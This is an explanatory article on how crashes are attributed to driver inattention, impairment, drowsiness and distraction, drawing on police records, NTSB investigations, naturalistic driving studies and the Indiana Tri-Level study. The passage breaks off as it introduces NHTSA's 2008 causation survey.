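# Human Error as a Cause of Road Crashes: What Counts as Inattention

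## How a road crash is given a recorded cause

Human error is the most common explanation for road crashes. *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, lists American and British studies whose investigators found it in 90% to 99% of the crashes they examined. Much of that error is called inattention, meaning that the driver gave too little attention, or none, to what safe driving required at that moment. How little is "too little" is disputed. Inattention is usually called distraction when the driver's attention had moved to a competing activity, such as a phone call.

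Somebody has to infer inattention after a crash, because it cannot be measured the way a skid mark can. They then record it on a form, in an investigation file or in a verdict, and what they record depends a good deal on who they are and what evidence they had.

### Errors and violations

"Error" has a narrower meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. In the standard scheme, the British psychologist James Reason defined it as the failure of planned actions to achieve their goal. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a comparison of definitions used in medicine, sets out his subdivisions. A mistake is the use of a wrong plan, as when a driver wrongly judges that there is room to overtake, pulls out as intended and meets an oncoming lorry. Slips and lapses occur when the plan is sound but the execution goes wrong. Slips are visible in what a person does and come from failures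 of attention, as when a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake. Lapses are failures of memory, such as forgetting to switch on the headlights. Both occur in very familiar tasks that people can perform without conscious attention, according to the British workplace-safety guidance applied in *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, and for most adults the drive home is such a task.

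A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. For example, a driver may choose to do 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone because the road is empty, and carry out that plan without error.

Researchers who study drivers use these words a little differently. *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, a survey of more than 1,600 drivers, defines lapses as absent-minded acts that pose no threat to other road users, and errors as misjudgements and failures of observation that may endanger them. Because these definitions include potential harm, the same absent-minded act could be a lapse or an error, depending on who else was on the road.

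### Police at the scene

In Britain, police officers who attend an injury collision complete a national record called STATS19. They may select up to six contributory factors, which are things they think helped cause the collision, and they mark each as "very likely" or "possible". According to the Department for Transport's *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties* (2025), officers need not investigate fully before choosing, and their choice does not assign blame. About a third of the collisions reported in 2024 have no usable factors recorded, either because no officer attended or because the officer selected none.

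The most common entry is "ineffective observation". The officer did not see this happen but infers it from a damaged car, something the driver ought to have noticed, and perhaps a witness's account. The inference may well be right, but knowing that there was a collision makes it hard to judge how noticeable the hazard was beforehand.

The form also affects which causes are recorded. Since late 2023, British forces have been moving from a list of 77 factors to a list of 37. In 2024, officers using the old list recorded distraction in 5% of collisions, and those using the new one in 11%. Drivers in some police areas are unlikely to have been twice as distracted as drivers in others, and the Department for Transport found little change between 2022 and 2024 among forces that kept the old list. The department's *STATS19 collection and use* (2026) gives more mundane explanations, drawn from interviews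 with officers and analysts in five police areas. Busy officers "use the quickest method", and others miss factors because they have not scrolled far enough down. Five areas are too few to show how much each habit matters.

American figures rest on police reports too. *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, reports distraction in 8% of fatal crashes and 12% of all police-reported crashes. The agency expects officers to miss cases. Often their only source is the surviving driver, who has little reason to admit to texting, and drivers who died cannot be questioned. One of the available codes is "lost in thought", which an officer could hardly establish unless the driver admitted it. The agency may also overcount, because it includes reports that mention only "inattention" without details.

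### Cameras in ordinary cars

In naturalistic driving studies, researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record their everyday driving, including any crashes, so they do not have to rely on drivers to admit they were distracted. NHTSA cites an estimate, based on such recordings, that distraction was involved in 29% of all US crashes in 2019, more than double the share in police reports.

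Some of that difference must come from what officers fail to discover. But a camera also records distraction that did not contribute to the crash, such as a driver chatting to a passenger when another car runs a red light. Video also shows only where a driver's eyes point and what their hands are doing, so a driver who stares at the road while thinking about a mortgage looks much like one who is watching the traffic.

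### Investigation after the event

Detailed investigation can substantially change the recorded causes of a crash. For *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* (2023), the Department for Transport asked British police forces to list the factors again for fatal collisions of 2021, at least 18 months after each collision, when forensic results were available. Across 1,053 collisions, the forces removed 36% of the original factors, and 41% of the factors on the final list were new. "Failed to look properly" fell from 26.6% of collisions to 21.7%, while impairment by drugs rose from 5.8% to 10.1%. Officers first recorded phone use in 14 collisions and later in 24, with only seven collisions on both lists.

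The department suggests that errors of looking and judging are easier to assign without a detailed investigation. That seems plausible, since police can still record "failed to look" when the toxicology report has not arrived. The comparison is imperfect, because London's Metropolitan Police had apparently already updated its first entries and forces supplied the second set on a different kind of form. But the national ranking of factors hardly changed, so the totals can be trusted more than the entry for any single crash.

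Teams that investigate crashes in depth can reconstruct speeds from damage and tyre marks, obtain phone records and read a car's data recorders. In some US surveys, investigators then name one "critical reason" for each crash. Smith points out that this label does not imply cause or fault.

### Safety boards and courts

A safety board investigates a small number of crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, ends its investigations with a statement of "probable cause". The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two of these investigations. In both crashes, a Ford struck stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. A camera behind the steering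 wheel tracks the driver's eyes.

Investigators of the crash in San Antonio, Texas, had unusually good evidence because the camera system had stored the driver's gaze direction five times a second over the last five seconds. He looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with three brief glances at the road in between. (The board gives the total time he looked at the road as 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another.) He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. The board named distraction, likely from the navigation system, in its probable cause. Yet the car's monitor had classed him as attentive throughout, because Ford had set it to register distraction only after a driver had looked away continuously for more than five seconds.

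The cause of the Philadelphia crash was harder to establish. The driver's eyes pointed at the windscreen for the full five seconds. A single image, taken two seconds before impact, shows an object resembling a phone in her left hand. Investigators could not interview her or examine the phone, and phone records show no call or text at the time. NTSB investigators nonetheless concluded from her lack of response to the hazard that she had disengaged from driving, likely because of the phone. This conclusion infers her state before the crash from the crash itself. The image and an earlier alert for looking away give it some independent support, but the board also estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit, and alcohol alone might explain why she did not respond.

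The board leaves fault to the courts, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when Newsday reported on it. A court may be able to compel testimony and records that a board never obtained. But it decides only whether the defendant broke a legal duty and whether the other side has proved it, so an acquittal would not show that a driver was paying attention.

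### A glance at a navigation screen

In this example with invented figures, two cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with the second car 1.5 seconds (20.8 m) behind the first. The first car brakes at 7 m/s² until it stops. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration: 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 m.

A follower who responds after 1.0 second covers 13.9 m before braking and, braking equally hard, another 13.8 m afterwards, which makes 27.7 m in all. The back of the leading car has come to rest 20.8 + 13.8 = 34.6 m ahead of where the follower's bumper was when the braking began. The follower stops about 7 m short. Since the two braking distances cancel, there is a quicker way to the same result:

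margin = speed × (time gap − response time) = 13.9 × (1.5 − 1.0) ≈ 7 m

Now suppose the follower is looking at a navigation screen when the leader brakes, and looks up 0.8 seconds later. The follower responds at 1.8 seconds, and the margin becomes 13.9 × (1.5 − 1.8), or about −4.2 m, which means the car needs 4.2 m more road than it has. It hits the leader at the speed it would have lost by braking over that distance, √(2 × 7 × 4.2) ≈ 7.6 m/s, or about 27 km/h.

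| Situation | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road, 1.5 s gap | 1.0 s | Stops 7 m short |
| Glance, 1.5 s gap | 1.8 s | Collides at about 27 km/h |
| Glance, 2.5 s gap | 1.8 s | Stops nearly 10 m short |
| Glance, 1.5 s gap, leader brakes at 5 m/s² | 1.8 s | Stops about 1.3 m short |
| Glance, leader does not brake | None needed | Nothing to record |

The glance could have been short. If it began 0.4 seconds before the car ahead braked, it lasted 1.2 seconds. If the car ahead had not braked, the police would not have filled in a form or recorded distraction, although the driver behind would have done the same thing.

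Under Reason's scheme, a driver's glance away from the road can be a slip, a mistake or a violation, even though a camera would record the same eye movement in each case. It is a slip if the driver meant to look away briefly but lingered, a mistake if the driver wrongly judged that a second was safe at that distance, and a violation if the driver knew it was unsafe and looked anyway.

### Three meanings of "cause"

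Calling the glance the cause of this collision could mean that it meets the counterfactual test, under which a factor is a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. The glance meets this test because the follower would have stopped in time with eyes on the road. The short gap and the leader's hard braking also meet it, so the test identifies several causes without ranking them.

This sense of cause is the most useful to people who want to prevent crashes. For *Towards Zero*, the British transport research organisation TRL coded police files on fatal collisions on England's main roads in 2014 and identified countermeasures that could have prevented or mitigated them. In a review of 450 fatal collisions from 2014 to 2016, TRL found that the known causes always involved a "people" component. Interventions can still target things other than people, since a longer gap or automatic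 braking would also have saved the driver in the illustration.

The test requires investigators to imagine an alternative, and the answer can depend on how they imagine it. In the Philadelphia case, NTSB investigators calculated that the stopped car would have been in view for about 5 seconds at the Ford's actual speed and for 7.9 seconds at the limit of 45 mph. They judged that an "attentive driver" at the lower speed would likely have had time at least to begin an evasive manoeuvre. But another car travelling ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the lane, and they could not establish when, so nobody knows how long the Ford's driver had a clear view.

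"Cause" may instead mean that glances of this kind make crashes more likely, a claim about many drives that no single crash can establish. The board cites a simulator experiment by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds from collision. After glances into the car shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. This is decent evidence that long glances are dangerous in general, but an investigator cannot use it to determine whether a particular glance mattered. Even a short glance, with a low average risk, can be decisive if the car in front happens to brake.

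The remaining meaning is blame, which requires a rule about what each driver should have done. A court might fault the follower for the glance, or for keeping too small a gap regardless of the glance, or fault the leader for braking hard without reason. The arithmetic is the same in each case. The factors that British police officers record do not assign blame, but the *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties* explains that the department does not publish them for individual collisions, partly because people might use them to accuse those involved.

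## Impairment, drowsiness and distraction: how they differ and how each is detected

Investigators need to know what condition the driver was in, whichever sense of "cause" they mean. Road safety agencies mostly sort these conditions into impairment, drowsiness and distraction.

| Condition | What goes wrong | How long it lasts | What remains after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment | Alcohol, a drug or illness reduces the driver's ability | Hours, in the case of alcohol | Alcohol or drugs in the blood, sometimes medical findings |
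| Drowsiness | The driver is failing to stay awake | Minutes to hours, with lapses into sleep of a few seconds | Nothing in the blood, often no sign of braking |
| Distraction | The driver's attention has moved to a competing activity | Usually seconds | Phone records, video or the driver's own account |

Suppose a drunk driver, a drowsy driver and a distracted driver each run into the back of a stationary queue. The wreckage may look much the same in each case, though the drivers failed in different ways. The drunk driver was looking at the queue but misjudged the distance and braked late. The drowsy driver's eyes had closed. The distracted driver was reading a message and would have braked normally if they had looked up a second earlier.

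Performance tests would not reliably separate drowsiness from alcohol impairment either. Macek (2026), in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, a report for the association of US state road safety offices, cites an experiment on people who had gone 17 to 19 hours without sleep. They performed as badly as people with 0.05 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, or worse.

The evidence also disappears at different speeds. Blood alcohol falls by roughly 0.015 g/dL an hour, so a driver who tests at 0.06 two hours after a crash was probably at about 0.09 when it happened, provided the body had absorbed all the alcohol by then. Investigators cannot calculate a driver's earlier sleepiness in this way.

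Agencies do not use the terms "impairment", "drowsiness" and "distraction" consistently. In its statistics, NHTSA classes both distraction and fatigue as types of inattention. Yet the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported in 2016 that the agency had widened its definition of impaired driving to include drowsy and distracted drivers. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) reviewed 56 earlier reviews and concluded that experts have no generally accepted definition of drowsiness or of distraction.

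### Alcohol and the 0.08 threshold

US agencies class a driver as alcohol-impaired at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 g/dL or more. Drivers' abilities decline gradually, starting below this legal threshold, and Utah and most European countries set their limits at 0.05 g/dL or lower.

According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), 11,904 people, or 30% of all road deaths, died that year in crashes involving at least one driver or motorcycle rider with a blood alcohol concentration at or above 0.08. The agency includes every such crash, whatever caused it. If a driver at 0.09 is waiting at a red light and a sober driver hits the car from behind and dies, that death is counted.

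To estimate how many crashes drink actually caused, researchers can compare how often people crash with and without it. If alcohol multiplies a driver's risk by R, the share of drinking drivers' crashes that would not have happened had they been sober is:

share caused = (R − 1) / R

If alcohol doubles the risk, it therefore accounts for half of these crashes. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, estimates that alcohol caused 94% of crashes involving a driver at or above 0.08, which would correspond to an R of about 17. If 94% also holds for deaths, about 700 of the 11,904 deaths would have happened anyway. So at this level of drinking, the number of crashes involving alcohol is a fairly good guide to the number alcohol caused, although blood samples can't show which crashes belong to the other 6%. The agency adds that speeding or another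 factor may also have helped cause the same crash.

The threshold also excludes some crashes that drink did cause, such as one in which a driver at 0.06 reacts a little too late.

When a driver's alcohol test result is missing, NHTSA estimates it statistically for the alcohol-impairment total. The official totals for drowsiness and distraction include only recorded cases, so the three totals are hard to compare.

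### Why a positive drug test does not show impairment

A positive drug test shows that a drug, or something the body made from it, was present, but not that the drug was affecting the driver at the time of the crash.

Alcohol is unusual because its concentration in the blood follows its concentration in the brain fairly closely, so a single threshold works reasonably well for most people. But when someone smokes cannabis, the blood level of THC, its main psychoactive ingredient, peaks within minutes and then drops steeply while the person is still intoxicated. Regular users can also have measurable THC in their blood days after they last smoked. The same test result may therefore come from an intoxicated occasional user or a sober regular one.

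Some tests detect traces of a drug that remain after its effects have worn off. England and Wales, for example, set a legal limit for benzoylecgonine, a breakdown product of cocaine that has little effect itself. A driver above the limit commits an offence, and the prosecution need not prove that the drug impaired their driving.

Tolerance also makes it harder to judge impairment from the level of a drug in the blood. A patient who has taken a steady dose of morphine for years may drive normally at a blood level that would put a first-time user to sleep. Ambulance crews also sometimes give injured drivers opioids or sedatives before anyone draws blood.

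Police can look for impairment more directly by asking a driver to walk along a line or stand on one leg. Badly injured drivers cannot do these tests, so toxicology is often the main evidence in their cases. When British police forces re-examined their fatal collisions from 2021, they recorded drug impairment more often. Laboratory results presumably explain much of the increase, and some of the additional drivers recorded as impaired may have had a drug in their blood without being impaired by it.

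### Measuring drowsiness while people drive

Researchers often measure drivers' sleepiness by asking them to rate it, usually on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting to stay awake). A driver who answers 7 feels sleepy but can stay awake without effort, while one who answers 8 needs some effort.

The scale is quick and researchers use it widely, but people can misjudge their own state, and answering a passenger's question may wake them up a little. The scale is of almost no use after a crash, because the driver's state has changed by then and the driver may have a reason to answer untruthfully.

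Cameras avoid the need to ask. The best-known camera measure is PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eyelid closure". It is the share of a period during which the eyelids cover most of the pupil, usually at least 80% of it:

PERCLOS = time with eyes at least 80% closed / total time observed

In a hypothetical example, an alert driver who blinks 15 times a minute, closing the eyes for 0.15 seconds each time, scores just under 4%. If drowsiness lengthens each closure to 0.6 seconds, the score rises to 15%.

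Fredriksson, Lenné and colleagues (2021) describe the performance of PERCLOS as modest in *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*. The paper concerns tests for Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Drivers show sleepiness in different ways, so any single measure misses some of them. The long observation period is also a problem, because systems typically calculate PERCLOS over about 20 minutes, and a driver who falls asleep for three seconds adds only 0.25 percentage points to the score.

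Even a three-second microsleep can be fatal at the wheel. Sleep researchers define a microsleep from brain-wave recordings as an intrusion of sleep lasting between 3 and 15 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in 3 seconds and 417 metres in 15. Drivers do not wear electrodes, so a car has to detect microsleeps from long eye closures instead. Researchers have linked closures of more than half a second to measures of driver risk, but a yawn or a squint into low sun can look like one.

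False alarms are therefore common. Fredriksson and colleagues understood the European legal standard to require systems to detect about 40% of drowsy episodes, and noted that algorithms able to do this wrongly flagged alert drivers 11% to 24% of the time. These errors matter more because drowsiness is rare. Macek cites an estimate, from recordings of everyday driving, that drivers are drowsy 1.57% of the time. In 10,000 moments of driving, 157 would be drowsy, and a system that caught 40% of them would flag 63. Even at the lower error rate, it would also flag 1,083 of the 9,843 alert moments, so only about one warning in 18 would be correct. This calculation is rough because the error rates come from tests, not ordinary traffic, but it explains why carmakers are wary of warning too readily.

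### Identifying a drowsy driver after the crash

Macek points out that a drowsy driver who survives a crash is likely to be wide awake when the police arrive. Even a traffic stop can remove the signs of drowsiness, since flashing lights and a siren rouse a tired driver for a while.

Investigators therefore work largely by elimination. The British sleep researchers Jim Horne and Louise Reyner published the best-known criteria in 1995. They counted a crash as sleep-related only if the vehicle ran off the road or into the back of another, there were no signs of braking, the driver could have seen the danger for several seconds beforehand, and the police officer at the scene suspected sleepiness. They excluded crashes involving drivers over the alcohol limit, mechanical faults, bad weather, speeding or close following.

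The several seconds of clear view help to rule out a momentary distraction, but not a longer one. Without the stored record of the San Antonio driver's glances at his navigation screen, an investigator might well have suspected that he had fallen asleep.

Horne and Reyner found that sleep-related crashes peaked at about 2 am, 6 am and 4 pm. Time of day was not one of their criteria for identifying these crashes, so the pattern was a real finding. Relying on the officer's suspicion is a weakness, however, because an officer is probably more likely to suspect sleep at 4 am than at noon.

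Australian transport safety officials later devised a definition of a fatigue-related crash that researchers could apply to existing crash records without relying on anyone's opinion. It includes single-vehicle crashes between midnight and 6 am or between 2 pm and 4 pm, and head-on collisions at any hour if neither vehicle was overtaking. It excludes crashes on roads with speed limits below 80 km/h and those involving pedestrians, unlicensed drivers or drivers over the alcohol limit.

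Researchers cannot use this definition to show that single-vehicle fatigue crashes happen mostly at night, because it selects crashes partly by time of day. If 1,200 otherwise eligible single-vehicle crashes were spread evenly around the clock, 50 in every hour, and none of the drivers was tired, the definition would still select 300 crashes between midnight and 6 am and 100 in the afternoon. An analyst would wrongly report 400 fatigue crashes, three-quarters of them at night.

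The definition is still useful for some purposes. It is inexpensive to apply and more consistent than police officers' impressions, because two analysts with the same records will get the same count. Its counts can also show a change from one year to the next, provided that other causes of night-time crashes have not changed.

### Three estimates of drowsy driving

US estimates of the share of fatal crashes that involve a drowsy driver differ more than tenfold. The lowest, based on police reports, is 1.5% of fatal crashes in 2023, with 633 deaths (Macek). This is slightly below the often-quoted 2%. Officers did not see the driver before the crash, and states have different policies on reporting suspected drowsiness.

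The highest of the three figures, 17.6%, comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024). The foundation, a research charity set up by the American motoring organisation AAA, estimated drowsiness among drivers for whom it had not been established, without finding new evidence about individual drivers. These cases made up 41% of drivers, according to Streetsblog USA's *Drowsy Driving Deaths May Be 10x More Frequent Than Official Stats Show* (2024).

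The foundation's researchers started with 20,292 drivers whose vehicles had been towed from crashes that federal investigators examined in depth. They used these cases to build a statistical model to predict drowsiness where the investigators could not determine it. To test the model, they hid whether some drivers were known to have been drowsy, then compared the predicted percentage of drowsy drivers with the real one. They then applied the model to all 208,727 drivers of cars, vans, pickups and SUVs in fatal crashes over the five years and estimated that 29,834 people died in crashes involving drowsy drivers.

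The method is reasonable and resembles how NHTSA already handles missing alcohol tests. But testing the model could show only that it worked for drivers whose condition investigators had established. Drivers whose condition stayed unknown may be different, partly because many of them died.

A milder form of the Australian problem recurs here. NHTSA explains that researchers infer additional drowsy-driving crashes from related factors such as the time of the crash, the number of passengers and the type of crash. The foundation reports that drowsiness was most common among drivers who crashed between 3 am and 7 am. If the original investigators relied on the time of the crash when they judged who had been drowsy, a model built on their judgements would reproduce that reliance.

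Macek calls 17.6% "probably the best available estimate" and uses the foundation's results to suggest 6,326 deaths in 2023, ten times the official figure. Those 6,326 deaths are about 15% of the year's total. The model does not cover crashes without a passenger vehicle, such as those involving only a motorcycle, which probably explains most of the difference from 17.6%.

The remaining estimate comes from direct observation. In a 2016 study for the AAA Foundation, researchers used recordings from a project that had fitted cameras to the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers between 2010 and 2013. They watched the drivers' eyes in the one to three minutes before 701 crashes and judged that about 9% of the crashes involved a drowsy driver. Among crashes serious enough to report to the police, the figure was 10.8%.

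This is the best evidence of the three about what drivers were doing, but most of the crashes were fairly minor, so 9% does not contradict 17.6%. A driver who falls asleep may leave the road at full speed without braking, so such crashes are probably fatal more often. In a brief on its newer research, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2024) summarises its earlier studies as finding drowsiness in as many as 6% to 10% of all crashes and 16% to 21% of fatal ones. Those ranges include the 9% and 17.6%, but the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks because the same foundation produced all these estimates, partly from the same kind of data. Still, 1.5% is almost certainly far too low, because it could be right only if officers caught nearly every case, and they have no means of doing so.

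### Counting distracted drivers

In 2024, the latest year with an official count, 3,208 people in the US died in crashes involving distracted drivers. That was 8% of all road deaths, the same share as in each of the previous four years. A share this steady may reflect police reporting habits as much as drivers' behaviour.

NHTSA thinks the count is too low for several reasons besides drivers' reluctance to admit distraction. Some police forms have no field for distraction, so the agency depends on the officer mentioning it in the written account. If the form is blank or the officer wrote "unknown", NHTSA leaves the driver out of the total. Forms also lag behind the devices that people use in cars. Only 437 of the 3,208 deaths occurred in crashes with recorded phone use.

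A smaller, opposite error makes distraction look more common than it is. The agency counts distractions outside the car, and officers do not always distinguish a driver looking at a billboard from one reading a street sign, which is part of driving.

NHTSA's own report on the economic cost of crashes gives a much higher estimate of 10,546 deaths in 2019, from the same analysis as the 29% share of crashes based on recordings of everyday driving. That estimate is also 29% of the little over 36,000 deaths on US roads that year, so the analysts appear to have applied the share for all crashes to deaths.

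That step assumes that distraction is as common in fatal crashes as in minor ones. The AAA Foundation's figures suggest that the share of crashes involving drowsiness differs between fatal and minor crashes by a factor of two or more, so the assumption about distraction needs its own evidence. The true number of deaths is probably well above 3,208, but 10,546 is a weak basis for estimating how far above.

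Cameras inside cars can detect some distraction as it happens, but a system that tracks only head position will miss drivers who keep their head facing the road and move only their eyes to read a phone. Fredriksson and colleagues describe this behaviour, which engineers call "lizard" behaviour, in contrast to "owl" behaviour, where the driver turns the whole head.

Many drivers switch back and forth between the phone and the road for 20 or 30 seconds at a time. The San Antonio driver did much the same, which is why his car's monitor registered no distraction.

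### When more than one condition is present

A driver struggling to stay awake on a motorway at night might start sending messages because it helps her stay alert, then drift into a lorry while typing. Phone records confirm the message, but no evidence of her drowsiness survives, so the police record distraction. Yet if she had slept well, she might have left the phone alone and not crashed.

Alcohol and drowsiness often occur together. The AAA Foundation estimates that a third of drowsy drivers in fatal crashes had been drinking. It also estimates that about 20% of drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher were drowsy, compared with 11% of those who had drunk nothing. These percentages come from the same model as the 17.6% estimate and share its weaknesses, but the overlap is plausible because alcohol is a sedative and people often drink late in the evening.

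Horne and Reyner's criteria and the Australian definition both exclude drivers over the alcohol limit. This makes sense for finding crashes that only sleepiness can explain, but researchers who use either one to count all sleepy drivers will undercount them, because they will miss some people who fell asleep at the wheel after drinking.

For the same reason, adding the official percentages for alcohol, drowsiness and distraction would be a mistake. A single crash can count towards all three. The Philadelphia crash in the NTSB's report, with evidence of both alcohol and phone use by the driver, would count towards at least two.

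Sudden illness can also be mistaken for drowsiness, because a driver who has a seizure may leave the road without braking, just as a sleeping driver does. Fredriksson and colleagues cite Swedish data in which about one fatal crash in ten involved a driver's sudden severe illness, and Australian research in which the share was 6% of injury crashes. Euro NCAP lets a car treat sudden illness as drowsiness or distraction that the driver fails to correct after a warning. This is sensible if the aim is to stop the car safely, but the resulting record would be poor evidence of what was wrong with the driver.

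### The US rule on detecting impairment in cars

In November 2021, Congress ordered the US Department of Transportation to require new passenger cars to detect impaired drivers and to prevent or limit their driving. Opponents call the requirement a "kill switch". The final rule was due within three years, with a possible extension of up to three more. NHTSA, which is responsible for writing it, asked for public comment in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 responses.

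NHTSA has still not issued a rule. In January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block funding for the requirement, according to Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you’re too impaired*. NHTSA's report to Congress the following month gave no date for a proposal. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that the agency had not formally proposed a rule as of 24 October 2026.

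NHTSA's main explanation is that the technology is not ready. The law requires passive detection, which the agency takes to mean that the driver does not have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. NHTSA knew of no production car that could passively measure whether a driver was at or above 0.08. Stopping a moving car is also a problem, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard.

Accuracy is the hardest problem, for the same reason that most drowsiness warnings would be false. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions or tens of millions of errors annually, but 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million.

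The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If a detector were wrong once in a thousand trips, for drunk and sober drivers alike, nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. AP's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?* reports a similar objection from the carmakers' trade association, which warns that one false alarm in 10,000 trips could affect thousands of unimpaired drivers a day. With NHTSA's figure for trips, that rate would produce about 62,000 false alarms a day.

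The conditions the rule will cover are also unsettled. The law allows a system to monitor a driver's performance for signs that the driver "may be impaired", measure whether blood alcohol is over the limit, or do both. A carmaker that measured only alcohol would not have to detect drugs, drowsiness or distraction. Performance monitoring could cover all three, depending on how NHTSA defines "impaired". FreightWaves' *Will NHTSA's Anti-Drunk-Driving Tech Mandate Survive 2025?* reports that the agency's 2024 notice extended to drowsy and distracted driving. However, the test methods and countermeasures in the agency's 2026 report concern alcohol.

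Alcohol is easier to write into a safety standard than drowsiness because US law requires an objective test. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, and engineers can set it to the same alcohol concentration every time. They have no such device for drowsiness, and Fredriksson and colleagues recommend testing drowsiness monitors on people who are genuinely drowsy. However, most driver-monitoring cameras on the market are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention and sudden illness, which the US law does not name.

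## The view that the cause is the driver's last failure

An investigator who knows that a driver was drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone still has to decide whether that caused the crash. A long-established approach is to work backwards from the impact to the last thing that went wrong and treat that as the cause. In most crashes somebody was steering or braking in the final seconds, or failing to, so the last failure is usually a driver's.

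The best argument for this approach is practical, since the last failure marks a point at which a person or device could still have prevented the crash. If drivers keep running into stationary traffic because they are looking elsewhere, safety campaigners can try to get them to watch the road, or carmakers can fit a system that brakes for them. Hauer (2020), in *Crash causation and prevention*, argues that knowing the causes of crashes brings possible remedies to mind, and that nobody can judge how promising a remedy is without knowing how often each cause arises.

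The best-known American figures come from two studies that counted causes in quite different ways.

### The Indiana study

Between 1971 and 1975, researchers at Indiana University collected data for NHTSA on crashes in Monroe County, Indiana. *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979) is named for the study's three levels of detail. The researchers gathered police reports on 13,568 crashes, sent technicians to the scenes of 2,258, and had a team of specialists investigate 420 of those in depth. The specialists interviewed drivers, inspected cars in a garage and reconstructed the vehicles' speeds and paths.

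They used the counterfactual test to decide whether a deficiency was a cause, and a crash could have any number of causes. The test fails in the unusual case where two failures coincide and either would have been enough to produce the crash, such as a heart attack at the same moment as a mechanical failure. Neither was necessary, because the crash would have happened without it. They therefore also counted a factor as a cause if it was sufficient by itself, though they doubted that they had ever seen a crash of this kind.

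The team rated each cause as certain, probable or possible. "Certain" meant they had no doubt, which they likened to 95% confidence. "Probable" corresponded to about 80%, and "possible" to anything from 20% to 80%.

In the final year the team also tried a more explicit method. Each specialist estimated the probability that a factor had been present and the probability that removing it would have prevented the crash. The team then averaged each set of estimates and multiplied the two averages. If the specialists were 90% sure that a driver had been inattentive, but saw only a 70% chance that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, the product would be 63%, well short of "probable". An officer who ticks "inattention" on a form makes both judgements at once, perhaps without realizing it.

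The table gives the in-depth team's results as percentages of crashes.

| Kind of factor | Certain | Certain or probable | Certain, probable or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.7% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| Road and environment | 12.4% | 33.8% | 46.0% |
| Vehicle | 4.5% | 12.6% | 25.2% |

People usually quote the figure of 92.6%, or 389 of the 420 crashes. The middle column adds up to 139% because a crash can have more than one kind of factor. For example, a crash in which a driver took an icy bend too fast counts under both "human" and "road and environment". A crash with two kinds of factor adds one extra entry, and a crash with all three adds two. At most 12.6% of crashes had all three, since only that many had a vehicle factor, so at least 26% (39 minus 12.6) had more than one kind. Since a third had a road or environmental factor, at most 66% can have had human factors alone.

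The Indiana figures support the claim that in about nine crashes in ten, a driver could probably have prevented the crash by doing better. They don't support the stronger claim that drivers alone cause nine crashes in ten.

A "deficiency" is a departure from something normal, so what counts as one depends on the standard of comparison. For drivers, the researchers chose "an alert, sober driver, employing good defensive driving practices". For vehicles, they chose a car that performed as its manufacturer had built it, and for the environment, good visibility and clear, dry roads. The standard was therefore stricter for drivers than for cars, because ordinary driving could fall short of it.

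Treat and colleagues call their choice of standards "somewhat arbitrary" and note that they would have recorded many more vehicle causes if they had assumed that a normal car had radar-operated anti-lock brakes. Automatic emergency braking is now common in new cars, so investigators who applied the Indiana rules using today's normal car as the standard would have to list the lack of such braking as a cause of many rear-end collisions. The human percentage need not fall, since the driver's error would still be listed, but that error would look less like the whole explanation.

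Among specific human causes, the team most often named improper lookout (23.1% of crashes), followed by excessive speed (16.9%) and inattention (15.0%). They recorded distraction inside the car separately, at 9.0%. These percentages overlap too.

The sample has some weaknesses. It came from one county, and the team could investigate a crash in depth only if the people involved agreed. Until February 1974 the technicians covered only ten hours a day, so they missed many night-time and drink-driving crashes. However, the technicians' verdicts on all 2,258 crashes put the human share at 90.3%, close to the specialists' figure. The result therefore probably does not depend on which 420 crashes the specialists saw, although both groups used the same definitions and would share any bias in them.

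### The national survey and its single reason

Thirty years later, at the request of Congress, NHTSA carried out a larger study, the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). It covers 5,471 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007, which the agency weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. Investigators listened to emergency radio channels and tried to reach each crash before the police had cleared it. They included only crashes that an ambulance service had responded to and that had damaged a car or other light vehicle badly enough to need towing. They also left out crashes between midnight and 6 am.

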